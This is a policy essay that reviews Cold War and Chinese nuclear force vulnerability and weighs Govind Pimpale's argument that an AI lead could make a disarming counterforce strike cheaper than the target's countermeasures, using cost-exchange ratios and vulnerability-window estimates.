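The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) gave a similar range. If Soviet accuracy stayed at 1,200 to 1,500 feet (about 370 to 460 metres), an attack would destroy 40 to 60 per cent of American land-based missiles. If it improved to 600 feet, the figure would pass 90 per cent by the mid-to-late 1980s. Actual Soviet accuracy turned out to be closer to the first assumption. In 1983 the Soviet Union decided to develop more accurate missiles, which it deployed in 1988. Podvig calculates that it did not reach the capability American intelligence had reported ten years earlier until 1991, and then only barely.

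The United States also knew what a response would cost. The planned force, which included new submarines and cruise missiles for the bombers, would cost $111.2 billion to buy and run from 1979 to 2000. Adding mobile MX missiles would cost another $25.2 billion, or 23 per cent more. The Navy could instead buy 12 more submarines and 768 accurate Trident II missiles for $28.7 billion. These figures are in 1978 dollars and exclude the warheads.

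The United States could have paid for the MX missile shelters it approved in 1979, but it cancelled them in 1981 and put 50 of the missiles into old silos. In 1983 a presidential panel, the Scowcroft Commission, argued that the vulnerability of one part of the force did not matter much as long as the other parts could survive. Submarines carried about half of American warheads, and bombers carried about half of the explosive power, adjusted for the area it could destroy.

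Fourteen years after Wohlstetter's warning, the United States chose to leave its silos exposed. It could accept this risk because it had bought submarines and bombers long before the Soviet Union could threaten the silos. It was also lucky that Soviet accuracy improved more slowly than expected.

### Soviet mobile missiles and protected waters

Soviet silos were weaker than American intelligence believed. American estimates put their strength at 5,000 psi or more, but Podvig's documents show that in 1979 only 24 per cent could withstand 1,500 psi. Another 41 per cent could withstand no more than 150 psi, and that share was the same in 1985. In 1978 American intelligence thought that about 650 of the 1,400 Soviet missiles in silos would survive an American first strike. The number that would actually have survived was about 300 a year later, and it fell as American missiles improved.

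The Soviet Union responded by putting missiles on trucks and trains, which took a long time. In 1969 it began work on the Temp-2S, the first truck-mounted ICBM of this period. It planned to have about 260 of them by 1985, but considered the missile unsatisfactory and gave it up in the SALT II negotiations. It began work on another truck-mounted missile, the Topol, in 1977 and deployed it in 1985. A missile carried by train followed in 1987. By 1990, 321 of the 1,398 Soviet ICBMs were mobile.

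In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office reported an argument that the MX would push the Soviet Union toward mobile missiles. By then, work on the Topol, a Soviet mobile missile, had begun. McNamara's action-reaction theory can explain this order of events, since he said that even a potential action triggers a reaction. But if a reaction can come before the action, almost any sequence of events fits the theory. Wohlstetter made a similar complaint when he called it a tautology.

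The Soviet Union adapted faster at sea. Its early missile submarines had to enter the Atlantic to come within range of the United States, passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain on the way. The US Navy had laid SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones, to listen for them. Sound slows as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises. It travels slowest in the layer between, which traps it and carries it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS used this layer to find a submarine's approximate location, and an attack submarine or aircraft then pinpointed it. Long and Green report that in 1970 alone American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

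In the 1970s the Soviet Union introduced Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near home. These waters were too shallow for the sound-trapping layer, and Soviet ships and aircraft could protect the submarines there. In response, the United States built ships that towed long lines of microphones, developed portable versions of SOSUS to lay near the protected waters, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. American submarines also tried to pick up the Deltas as they left port.

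Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that the United States could identify individual Soviet submarines and that an American attack submarine was trailing each one at sea. Soviet behaviour suggests that Moscow took this threat seriously, though it might not have known how exposed its submarines were without its spy ring inside the US Navy.

### How much American intelligence could see

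The United States began hunting for Soviet mobile missiles as soon as they appeared. In July 1985 President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the mobile missiles.

Each launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, guards and a support vehicle with a field kitchen. Long and Green argue that the convoys' radios probably revealed their locations. Satellites could locate a transmitter to within several kilometres, but the content of its messages could reveal its position much more precisely. If a crew reported by code name each time it reached a launch site, analysts could eventually work out which site each name meant. A Russian officer, citing Western press reports, wrote that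 the United States had found the missile trains in the 1980s by intercepting their coded signals.

The United States also worked on a stealthy drone that could follow the missiles from inside Soviet airspace, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended. Meanwhile, the Air Force looked for ways to aim its missiles faster. By 1988 one study had found a way to give ten Minuteman missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes.

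Even with an accurate location for the truck, the attack would have needed many warheads. During 12 minutes of retargeting and about half an hour of flight, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could reach any point along 84 kilometres of a single road. Covering that much road would take about 34 warheads, if each clears 2.5 kilometres, to destroy one missile carrying a single warhead. The drone was meant to remove this delay by watching the truck until the end of the attack.

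Long and Green argue that analysts who thought submarines and mobile missiles were almost impossible to find were wrong about the intelligence. They do not say that an American first strike would have worked at any time. The evidence for submarines is strong, since it includes the collisions and the testimony of the officers involved. The evidence for mobile missiles is much thinner. The NSA history describes the agency's work against them on two pages, which censors blacked out completely. Even meeting the American goal of destroying 75 per cent of the missiles would have left 72 of the 288 Topols the Soviet Union had in 1990, each with an 800-kiloton warhead.

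Still, this evidence weakens the claim that the race favoured survivability. A state can't respond to a threat it doesn't know about, and a broken code, a tapped cable or a sensor that could see into the MX shelters may give no warning. Governments also keep many such intelligence successes secret, so public histories probably overstate how well hiding worked.

Long and Green also explain why the failed hunt for Scuds in 1991 is a misleading precedent. American intelligence had not mapped Iraq's launch sites before the war, and Iraqi crews received orders by telephone line or courier, so there was little to intercept. A nuclear force could also avoid radio to protect its missiles, but its orders would arrive slowly, and its trucks would have to stay near telephone lines or known meeting points. Otherwise the government would have to give up some control and let crews decide for themselves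 when to fire.

### China's silo fields

China's nuclear force was vulnerable for longer than either superpower's. For decades China kept about 20 ICBMs in silos, and two warheads per silo could have destroyed them with high probability. The United States deployed the accurate Trident II submarine missile in 1990. China began fielding truck-mounted ICBMs in the mid-2000s, and satellite pictures did not reveal its three large new silo fields until 2021.

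Outside experts noticed the weakness well before China built the fields. Lieber and Press had argued that the odds of a first strike against China strongly favoured the United States. In 2015 Long and Green suggested that a stealthy drone might reach western and even central China by flying from Afghanistan across northern Pakistan, avoiding the dense air defences on the coast. They predicted that China would not accept a decisive disadvantage forever. In *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017), Milne calculated that the United States and China were vulnerable to each other, but that the United States might still be able to reduce the damage under some conditions. Milne also interviewed experts and former officials from both countries, who agreed that the vulnerability was mutual but were unsure it would last.

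China has since added 320 silos, and its stockpile has grown from about 320 warheads in 2020 to 620 in January 2026. It has published no costs. The effect on an attacker is easier to estimate:

- Two warheads for each of 20 silos takes 40 warheads.
- Two warheads for each of China's 343 silos takes 686, or 39 per cent of the 1,770 that the United States has deployed.
- Adding Russia's 126 silos brings the total to 938, more than half of the deployed force.

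If only about 100 of the new silos hold missiles, which is close to the Pentagon's estimate, and the United States can't tell which ones, it must use 640 warheads against the new fields, or more than six for each missile. But the United States already owns these warheads and could load others from storage, so it has not yet had to buy more because of the fields. As with the MX shelters, protection increases sharply only when the silos outnumber the warheads available to attack them.

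China's economy grew enormously during the 30-year delay, so a shortage of money doesn't explain it. Milne writes that Chinese policy had long appeared consistent with accepting mutual vulnerability. Chinese leaders may have thought that a small chance of losing a few cities was enough to deter the United States. If so, they were relying more on American caution than on their silos. They may be expanding now because they fear a first strike, but a larger force could also help China deter American intervention in a war over Taiwan, get warheads past missile defences, or gain status. The silo fields are therefore weaker evidence of a reaction to counterforce than their timing suggests.

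### What a few cases without a strike can support

The table lists when each force became vulnerable, or when its owner had clear warning, and when the countermeasure entered service. The dates are approximate because threats develop over several years.

| Exposed force | Threat | Answer | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers and early missiles | 1960: satellites can find every base | 1970: over 1,200 new silos; 1974: first missiles for hardened silos | 10 to 14 |
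| American silos | 1969: warning; 1988: accurate Soviet missiles | Silos left exposed; submarines and bombers already in service | None built |
| Soviet submarines in the Atlantic | Late 1960s: American submarines follow them | 1970s: longer-range missiles and protected waters | About 5 |
| Soviet silos | 1970: American multiple-warhead missiles | 1985: Topol trucks | 15 |
| Chinese silos | 1990: Trident II | Mid-2000s: trucks; 2021: silo fields | 15 to 31 |

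Except at sea, the new protection took ten years or more to arrive, and the United States never fixed the vulnerability of its silos. Cost does not explain the delays well. RAND's better Soviet force would have cost about a sixth more, and the mobile MX about a quarter more than the forces the United States already planned. The delays came from bureaucratic habit, local opposition, failed designs and leaders who thought the existing force was good enough. Anyone forecasting from cost-exchange ratios alone would have expected these states to protect their forces sooner.

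No state attacked during these gaps, perhaps because enough weapons would have survived, but potential attackers had other reasons to hold back. A leader considering a first strike could not test it, and an error would be catastrophic. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that even an attack expected to destroy 90 per cent of American land-based missiles had a 5 per cent chance of destroying only 75 per cent, which would leave 250. Leitenberg thought that most published estimates exaggerated what such attacks could do because they ignored these kinds of uncertainties. Political leaders may also not have wanted to start a nuclear war, however good the odds.

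The small number of cases makes the record weaker still. If the threatened state in each of the table's five cases had a 30 per cent chance of adapting too late and suffering a disarming strike, and the cases were independent, all five would still have ended without a strike about 17 per cent of the time. The record therefore cannot rule out a danger that large, although it makes a 50 per cent chance unlikely, since all five would then have ended without a strike only about 3 per cent of the time. The cases are not independent, however, because four of them belong to the same rivalry.

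Milne found that the technical basis for a lasting balance existed by the early or mid-1960s, yet both superpowers kept trying to break out of it for the rest of the Cold War. They spent heavily on accurate missiles, submarine hunting and missile defence, but neither became confident enough to depend on a first strike. Their failure is better evidence that retaliation is difficult to escape than the absence of war is, because both rivals were determined and well funded.

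These attempts to threaten retaliatory forces also failed at a time when new weapons took years to develop. The Soviet Union took five years to deploy its accurate missiles after deciding to develop them. The American programme against mobile missiles began in 1985, but the Air Force fielded its faster aiming system only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A retaliating side that needed ten or fifteen years to adapt could survive because its rival also needed years to turn an idea into a working weapon. None of the five cases shows what happens when one side can develop weapons several times faster than the other.

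## Whether an AI lead could make counterforce cheaper than survival

If one state could design and build weapons much more cheaply than its rival, the old cost comparisons might stop protecting the rival. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argues that AI could open such a gap. The argument appears in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), and Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, works through the engineering. It has four steps:

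1. No state has been able to disarm a major rival because doing so cost too much, not because physics ruled it out.
2. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold.
3. Only the state with the AI lead gets this saving.
4. The cost-exchange ratio therefore turns against the retaliating side, and the leader can afford the satellites, drones and interceptors that a disarming strike needs.

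The tenfold saving is the easiest step to test, because Pimpale supplies the accounts of two companies that build rockets.

### Where a tenfold saving would come from

Pimpale expects large savings because aerospace companies employ many engineers, lawyers and administrators. A 2021 study by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues put aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI. That ranking describes how much of an industry's work AI might affect, not how much money it would save. Real estate has about the same score, for example, but that doesn't imply that houses will become ten times cheaper.

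The company accounts are better evidence. The table uses figures for Rocket Lab in 2024 and Firefly Aerospace in 2025 from edgar.tools, a site that compiles American company filings. Percentages are rounded.

| Spending | Rocket Lab | Firefly |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $174 million (28%) | $200 million (48%) |
| Administration and sales | $132 million (21%) | $91 million (22%) |
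| Production | $320 million (51%) | $129 million (31%) |
| Total | $626 million | $420 million |

If AI made research and administration ten times cheaper and production costs stayed the same, Rocket Lab's total costs would fall by a factor of 1.8, to about $351 million, and Firefly's by a factor of 2.7, to about $158 million. Even if research and administration were free, the totals would fall by factors of only 2.0 and 3.3.

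The general rule is

fall in total cost = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/10)

where s is the share of spending that becomes ten times cheaper. If s is half, the total falls 1.8 times, and if s is 90 per cent, it falls 5.3 times. The next table shows how much depends on the factory. Research and administration are ten times cheaper in every row.

| Production becomes cheaper by a factor of | Rocket Lab's total falls | Firefly's total falls |
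|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 6.6 times | 7.7 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 10 times |

Cutting total costs tenfold therefore requires cutting production costs too. Even if research and administration cost nothing, Rocket Lab would still have to cut production costs by 80 per cent and Firefly by 67 per cent.

Larger production runs would lower unit costs, but slowly. RAND's missile-defence team assumed a 10 per cent fall for each doubling of output. At that rate, an 80 per cent cut takes about 15 doublings, or some 45,000 times as much output. If unit cost fell 20 per cent with each doubling, the same cut would still take about 160 times as much.

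Pimpale's partial answer is that production includes office work. Engineers test the product, plan the factory and check quality, and the price of a purchased part includes the supplier's engineering. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its camera, casing and electronics may be worth a few thousand. Most of the rest pays for research and testing spread over few sales. If AI cut the suppliers' costs too, the saving could be well above 2.7.

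But research budgets also pay for hardware. Firefly Aerospace reports that its 2025 operating expenses, the research and administration in the table, included $122 million in pay and $77 million in materials and consumables. If AI cut all of that pay to a tenth and nothing else changed, Firefly's total cost would fall by a factor of only 1.35. The accounts don't show how much of the price of materials covered other companies' engineering, so 1.8 to 2.7 is a reasonable working range rather than a ceiling.

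The forecast has held up best on software. Pimpale expected AI to complete multi-day programming tasks in the early 2030s. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that public models could already complete some software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. Physical engineering is a harder case because somebody still has to build and test a prototype. Pimpale accepts that, past a certain point, better AI would not speed up a project that is waiting for test results. His largest technical doubt is about mass production, because much of the knowledge that makes a factory work well has not been written down.

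### The price of the next interceptor

The cost-exchange ratio depends on the price of the next unit, so a tenfold fall in total spending would not necessarily cut the ratio tenfold. Research is mostly a fixed cost. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of development and a command network from $12 billion to $1.2 billion would reduce the programme's total cost from $20 billion to $9.2 billion, but the ratio would still be 1.3.

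AI would probably raise the chance that a government starts a programme more than the chance that it wins the arms race that follows. This matters most for projects that governments have never started because of the upfront cost, such as a radar network for tracking missile trucks.

Pimpale gives a detailed estimate for one weapon. An interceptor in the American system in Alaska and California costs about $70 million, and he thinks an efficient company such as SpaceX could make it for perhaps a quarter of that without AI. AI would then cut the cost to about $3 million. In his estimate, the cost falls about 23-fold in total, and AI accounts for a factor of about six. The other factor of four comes from a more efficient manufacturer, which a state without an AI lead might also find.

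The $3 million estimate includes $1 million to $2 million for a rocket. He compares this rocket to Rocket Lab's small Electron, which cost the company $5.7 million per launch in 2024. Dividing that by 1.8, the saving factor in Rocket Lab's accounts, gives about $3.2 million for the rocket alone, so his estimate already assumes large factory savings.

Construction costs also limit the savings. Each of these interceptors sits in a silo costing about $21 million, and Pimpale expects AI to do little to lower the price of digging and concrete. With one $3 million interceptor per silo, the cost of each, including the silo, falls from $91 million to $24 million, less than fourfold. If seven interceptors could share one silo, each would cost $6 million, a 15-fold reduction. That would take a new launch site design, which AI might well help with.

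### What a one-sided saving does to the ratio

Let k be the factor by which the disarming side's costs fall while the retaliating side's stay the same. The disarming side can buy the same answer for 1/k of the money, so

new ratio = old ratio ÷ k

The ratio falls below 1 only if k is larger than the old ratio. Pimpale illustrates the reversal with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, a ratio of 10. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000. But he forecasts a tenfold cut, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

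The table applies three values of k to ratios from the earlier comparisons, several of which rest on invented prices.

| What the retaliating side buys | Old ratio | k = 1.8 | k = 2.7 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another missile submarine on patrol | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Another silo with a missile | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Quieter submarines | 8.7 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Twice the area for Midgetman trucks | 13 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
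| A truck decoy that always works | 16 | 8.9 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| Submarine decoys | 65 | 36 | 24 | 6.5 |
| Another missile, against interceptors in orbit | 200 | 111 | 74 | 20 |

Adding silos stops being worthwhile at even the smallest saving, but most ways of making weapons harder to find remain worthwhile at a tenfold saving, at least on paper. The tenfold column is generous to the disarming side in places, because the hunters in the submarine rows are attack submarines, which take years of shipyard labour, and the warheads aimed at silos contain plutonium as well as electronics.

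The retaliating side needs a ratio above 5 against a rival with five times its budget. At k = 10, only the last two rows have ratios that high.

The disarming side could also use the saving to aim for fewer survivors. At k = 2.7, the price of a warhead falls from $40 million to about $15 million. Aiming three warheads at each of 100 silos would then cost about $4.4 billion, compared with $8 billion for two per silo at the old price, and the expected number of surviving missiles would drop from 4 to 0.8.

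Accuracy might change the ratio for silos more than price does. Pimpale expects AI to improve warhead guidance, which is largely a matter of software and signal processing. He suggests that a warhead that typically missed by 10 to 15 metres could destroy a silo with an explosion of only 0.3 kilotons. The formula used for Soviet missiles supports this. It gives such a warhead about an 87 per cent chance of destroying a silo that can withstand 2,000 psi if its typical miss were 15 metres, and 99 per cent if it were 10.

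If each warhead that reaches a silo has a 99 per cent chance of destroying it, the disarming side needs only about one warhead for each extra silo instead of 3.25. The ratio of its costs to the defender's then falls from 1.3 to 0.4 with no change in prices, or to about 0.9 if 15 per cent of the missiles fail before they arrive. Better aim does not help against a silo that is already empty or a missile truck whose position is unknown.

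### How far money can overcome physics

Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do at once. It must prevent a launch on warning, find the submarines, find the mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He writes that all six have been too expensive to achieve.

Cost is a poor explanation for some of the obstacles to counterforce. The longer study rates launch on warning as the obstacle that an attacker needs AI least to overcome, because submarine missiles on low, fast paths could already reach inland targets in about ten minutes. The risk that the other side reacts in time is what stops the attacker. The nuclear taboo is a reluctance to kill millions of people, and the proposed way around it is to use very small, accurate warheads that might kill tens of thousands.

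Lower costs matter much more when the task is to cover a large area with sensors that already work. A tenfold saving would cut the price of the 100,000 underwater drones from $500 billion to $50 billion, about 6 per cent of annual US defence spending of more than $800 billion. For mobile missiles, Pimpale thinks a suitable radar network could be built today without any AI advantage. The same saving would cut its price from about $300 billion to $30 billion. That is still more than twice the value of China's mobile launchers at the invented price used earlier, but a rich state might pay it.

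Money helps much less when the signal is too weak to detect. The longer study accepts much the same physical limits that led Sanchez to doubt that the sea would become transparent, and adds that satellites cannot see submarines under sea ice. Pimpale replies that several imperfect sensors could work together, and that most of the improvement would come from software.

He also suggests that an attacker could wait for clear weather and then use lidar satellites, which he says can detect submarines within about 200 metres of the surface. Any boat below the laser's reach would stay hidden even in clear weather. Clouds also make this a long wait if every boat must be visible at once. If five boats were in places with unrelated weather, each cloudy half the time, the sky would be clear over all five about one day in 32. At 80 per cent cloud cover, it would be one day in 3,125, or less than once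 in eight years. Boats in the same protected waters share weather, which would improve the attacker's odds, and drones might keep following a boat after the clouds returned.

One speculative technology, a compact neutrino detector, would change this. A submarine's reactor gives off roughly a billion billion neutrinos a second, and no shielding can stop them. They are also extremely hard to detect, and one existing detector uses about 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes that quantum effects could make such detectors far smaller, though he says nobody knows whether this is physically possible. If it is, AI research might find a way to do it, but that would take a discovery in physics, not just cheaper manufacturing.

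### Who else gets cheaper engineering

Pimpale assumes in his article that the rival's costs stay the same. His longer study differs slightly, because there he expects Russia to use openly released models that are several years behind the best. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the gap was only about three months in December 2026.

States without leading AI companies already use AI in weapons work. SIPRI (2026) reports that India uses it in manufacturing its nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles. The report gives no figure for the savings, so it is evidence that the tools spread but not of how much they save. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* says more generally that rivals may use the same technologies to restore the balance, but that it is not yet clear how.

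If the retaliating side's costs fall by a factor m, each of its dollars buys m times as much protection, and the formula becomes

new ratio = old ratio × m ÷ k

If AI cuts both sides' costs equally, the ratio of attack cost to protection cost does not change. If it cuts the leader's costs tenfold and its rival's threefold, the ratio falls by a factor of 3.3, from 1.3 to 0.4 for a new silo and from 8.7 to 2.6 for quieter submarines. If the rival saved nothing, the submarine ratio would fall to 0.9, but a saving of 15 per cent would be enough to keep quieting at break-even.

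Access to the same AI would not guarantee equal savings, though, because the two sides buy different things. Take the $100 million silo and missile, and suppose $21 million of it is construction that AI cannot cheapen. If everything else becomes ten times cheaper, the price falls to about $29 million, so m is about 3.5. Whether that is enough depends on the other side's construction:

- If the disarming side's $40 million warhead becomes fully ten times cheaper, the ratio for a new silo falls to 0.45, even though both sides have the same AI.
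- If $10 million of the $40 million pays for silos or submarines that AI can't cheapen, k is about 3.1 and the ratio rises slightly, to about 1.5.

A retaliating side that relies on concrete could therefore see its position worsen even if it is not behind in AI. As design becomes cheap, factories and building crews account for more of the total cost, which favours a country with strong industry. Pimpale thinks slower AI progress would help China for this reason, although he is mainly thinking of chips and electricity.

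### Nets, tunnels and decoys

Some protection is so cheap that the retaliating side hardly needs AI to afford it. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this their main objection in a March 2026 interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours. A state can cover roads with netting, build decoys or make its launchers drive faster. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, and each increases the area or number of targets the attacker must deal with.

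Pimpale agrees that such measures are cheap at first, and describes how they could become expensive:

1. Radar satellites find trucks on open roads. The owner covers remote government roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar.
2. Ordinary cameras see through the mesh. The owner adds opaque fabric.
3. Laser satellites detect exhaust gas leaking through the fabric. The owner seals and ventilates the tunnels, or gives the trucks electric power from a rail.

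At a hypothetical $2 million per kilometre, 500 kilometres of mesh would cost $1 billion. If the attacker needed a satellite network to see through it, and that network cost $30 billion even after a tenfold saving, the attacker would spend 30 times as much as the defender. Sealed tunnels at $50 million per kilometre would cost $25 billion, which would bring the ratio close to 1. The trucks could then no longer use ordinary roads, and the system would look like the MX shelters that the United States abandoned.

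The last step in that sequence is the least convincing. Nobody has built a satellite that can pick out one truck's exhaust from orbit, and Pimpale notes that other heavy vehicles in the tunnels could cause false detections. The owner could therefore stop at fabric and add ordinary trucks as decoys.

Decoys raise the same difficulty in a form that is easier to calculate. The truck decoy's ratio of 16 assumes that every decoy works. If only a share f of them fool the attacker's sensors, the ratio is

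16 × f × m ÷ k

| Disarming side's saving (k) | Retaliating side's saving (m) | Share of decoys that must work to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6% |
| 2.7 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 3 | 21% |

AI could change f as well as the prices. Better image analysis would expose more decoys. But AI could also make a decoy truck move like a real one without a crew, which weakens Pimpale's point that large numbers of decoys would need too many staff. At sea, an autonomous drone could imitate how a missile submarine behaves as well as how it sounds, and SIPRI mentions Indian work on underwater drones for use as decoys.

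Analysts disagree about whether an AI lead would do more to help the side attacking retaliatory forces or the side protecting them. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Edward Geist's view that AI may improve deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". Winter-Levy gives a reason to expect this in missile defence. Software that separates warheads from decoys has to learn from examples, and the state that makes the decoys controls most of the examples. It can hide its tests, or put misleading signals into them when it knows a rival is watching.

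Pimpale's best reply for missile defence is that a laser could distinguish warheads from decoys. A laser pulse would boil a thin layer off each object in space, and the recoil would push a light balloon off course but hardly move a heavy warhead, so the interceptors would know which to hit. The retaliating side could answer with heavier decoys, but it would then carry fewer real warheads. In the earlier silo example, exposing eight of every nine decoys cut the ratio from 2.4 to about 1.1, so even a very good laser alone would remove most, but not all, of the retaliating side's advantage. Combined with interceptors that cost a few million dollars each, the laser would reverse it.

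The analysis so far assumes that relative cost has kept retaliation possible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* instead argues that each advance in missiles was small and slow enough for the other side to keep up. Its example is a United States that acquired a fully developed ICBM in the mid-1950s, while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. Missile submarines would have been just as good an investment for the Soviet Union, but it would not have had any yet.

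## Whether the target could adapt faster than an AI leader could build

A countermeasure that costs a tenth as much as the attack it defeats is useless if it is ready a year too late. The cost-exchange ratio doesn't account for timing; it compares spending as if both sides had time to build. A state with an AI lead could therefore disarm its rival even if countermeasures cost less than the attack, provided it fielded a working system before the rival noticed and responded.

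The disarming side has to research its system, test it, manufacture it and deploy it. The retaliating side has to notice the threat, decide on an answer and carry it out. If the answer comes late, the retaliating side's forces are exposed for

window = (time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the answer) − (research + testing + production + deployment)

Both sums start on the day the disarming side begins work. A negative result means the target's countermeasure is ready before the threat, so no window of vulnerability opens. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy also compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast threatened states adapt. Slow bureaucracy in the target state can open a window as easily as fast AI progress can.

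### Slow, quick and immediate answers

Suppose the disarming side needs four years to build a network that can find missile trucks and submarines. Research takes six months, testing a year, production 18 months and deployment a year. The retaliating side notices after 18 months, when testing ends. It then takes six months to decide on any response that requires building something, but only about a month in all to put its existing forces on higher alert.

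The table shows how long the retaliating side would be exposed if it relied on each response alone. Two of the times come from Pimpale, who expects new submarines to take five to seven years even if AI does most of the design work, and thinks a state could put up netting and decoys for its trucks within a few months. The other times are invented.

| Answer | Months to carry out | Months exposed if it notices at month 18 | Months exposed if it notices only at month 48 |
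|---|---|---|---|
| New submarines | 72 | 48 | 78 |
| A new silo field | 36 | 12 | 42 |
| More warheads on existing missiles | 12 | 0 (ready 12 months early) | 18 |
| Decoys and netting | 6 | 0 (ready 18 months early) | 12 |
| Dispersing trucks, sending more boats to sea | 1, including the decision | 0 (ready 29 months early) | 1 |

New submarines come too late in either case. Quicker countermeasures are ready in time if the retaliating side notices the threat early, but each works only against certain threats. Extra warheads help against interceptors but don't protect a submarine that an enemy is already following, and netting hides trucks but doesn't protect silos. A state therefore needs a quick countermeasure for each force it relies on.

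If AI halves the whole programme to two years, the retaliating side notices after nine months. Its decoys are still ready three months before the programme is complete, but its extra warheads are ready three months after and its silo field 27 months after. To finish before even the decoys are ready, the disarming side would have to complete the programme in about 19 months.

The six months allowed for a decision is the most doubtful number here. A government could take two years to choose decoys and still be in time against the four-year programme, but it would have only nine months against the two-year programme. In most of the historical cases, new protection took ten years or more to arrive, and at that pace any countermeasure that has to be built would come too late.

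### Pimpale's two to five years

Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead could develop a disarming capability in two to five years. He estimates that finding submarines would take two to four years, mainly because of the satellites, and that building missile defences would take three to five, because factory output and the rate of rocket launches limit the pace. He thinks the means of delaying a launch on warning are mostly available already.

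Missile defence would take the longest, so if the state worked on all the parts at once, his own figures point to three to five years. The two-year end of his range would fit only an attacker so sure of finding everything that it needed few interceptors, yet he also writes that missile defence makes the whole scheme viable. The estimates are judgements with no detailed schedule behind them, and he does not define a sufficient lead, so measuring how far ahead one country's AI is would not be enough to test them.

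*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* starts from a similar number but is more cautious. The Trump administration expected to build Golden Dome in about three years, which the essay calls a generous estimate. Even three years would give a rival time to add warheads or sabotage the project. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China went from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2025, or about 80 a year. At that rate, China would add about 240 more in three years. Estimates that start from 320 warheads in 2020 imply about 50 a year, or 150 more over the same period.

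Pimpale replies that such countermeasures only delay the leader. While the target develops them, the leader develops ways to defeat them, and its better AI lets it finish sooner each time.

That claim depends on how long a round takes. Suppose the retaliating side notices each of the leader's projects three-eighths of the way through, as in the example, and then needs 12 months to field its next countermeasure.

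- If the leader takes 24 months to defeat each answer, the next one is ready after 21 months, and the retaliating side is never exposed.
- If the leader takes 12 months, the next answer is ready after 16.5 months. The retaliating side is exposed for 4.5 months in every 16.5, or about 27 per cent of the time.
- If the leader takes six months, the exposure rises to about 58 per cent.

So Pimpale is right if the leader can get new sensors or software into service in well under 19 months. That is plausible for software but harder for satellites, which he expects to take at least a year or two.

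The leader also needs every force to be exposed at once. If trucks, submarines and silos were each exposed 27 per cent of the time, at unrelated times, all three would be exposed together about 2 per cent of the time, or roughly a week a year. A leader could improve those odds by holding back each new capability until all were ready. The retaliating side can likewise hold back a few decoy designs, so that the enemy's software has no data on them.

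### The case that deterrence will probably hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani set out the opposing view in a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay and again in the interview. They doubt that a state could recognise a window of vulnerability, prepare for it and be confident enough in it to attack while it lasted, though they do not rule out that such windows could exist.

They also argue that even if a breakthrough came overnight, armed forces would still have to test the equipment, rewrite their plans and rehearse an operation with thousands of steps, without alarming the target. Winter-Levy calls the length of this delay unknowable. Pimpale accepts much of this and names coordination as the biggest uncertainty in degrading a launch on warning. A first strike would take months of preparation, and any leak could send the target's trucks onto the roads and its submarines to sea. If preparations began only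 when a window of four or five months opened, the window would close before the leader was ready.

However, the retaliating side's institutions have also been slow so far. The stronger part of the argument is that the disarming side needs all of its slow steps to succeed and can't test the whole attack in advance, while the retaliating side needs only a few of its weapons to survive.

Winter-Levy describes a dispute over how few weapons would have to survive for an attack to seem worthwhile. Most academic experts think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the attacker. American governments have long put more value on limiting damage, and see a large difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who cared mainly about limiting damage might therefore see several usable windows where one who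 agreed with the academics might see none.

### A century of progress in ten years

The same race could go badly for the state that leads. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040, sensors would have advanced as much as they would in a century at the old rate, reaching the level planners might now expect around 2130. The last of the 12 Columbia-class submarines would begin its first patrol facing sensors fifty years ahead of those expected when it retires.

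Pruet and colleagues use the scenario as an illustration and do not predict dates. They report that researchers disagree about how much AI will speed up science and that few studies have measured the effect.

Faster research would also lead to deployed sensors more slowly than the scenario suggests. Suppose a new sensor normally takes four years of research, two of sea trials, three of production and one of deployment. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the total falls from ten years to 6.4, a speedup of about 1.6 times. A tenfold speedup would require AI to accelerate every other stage just as much. AI could not change some physical limits at all, such as how steeply a hull's magnetic effect fades with distance.

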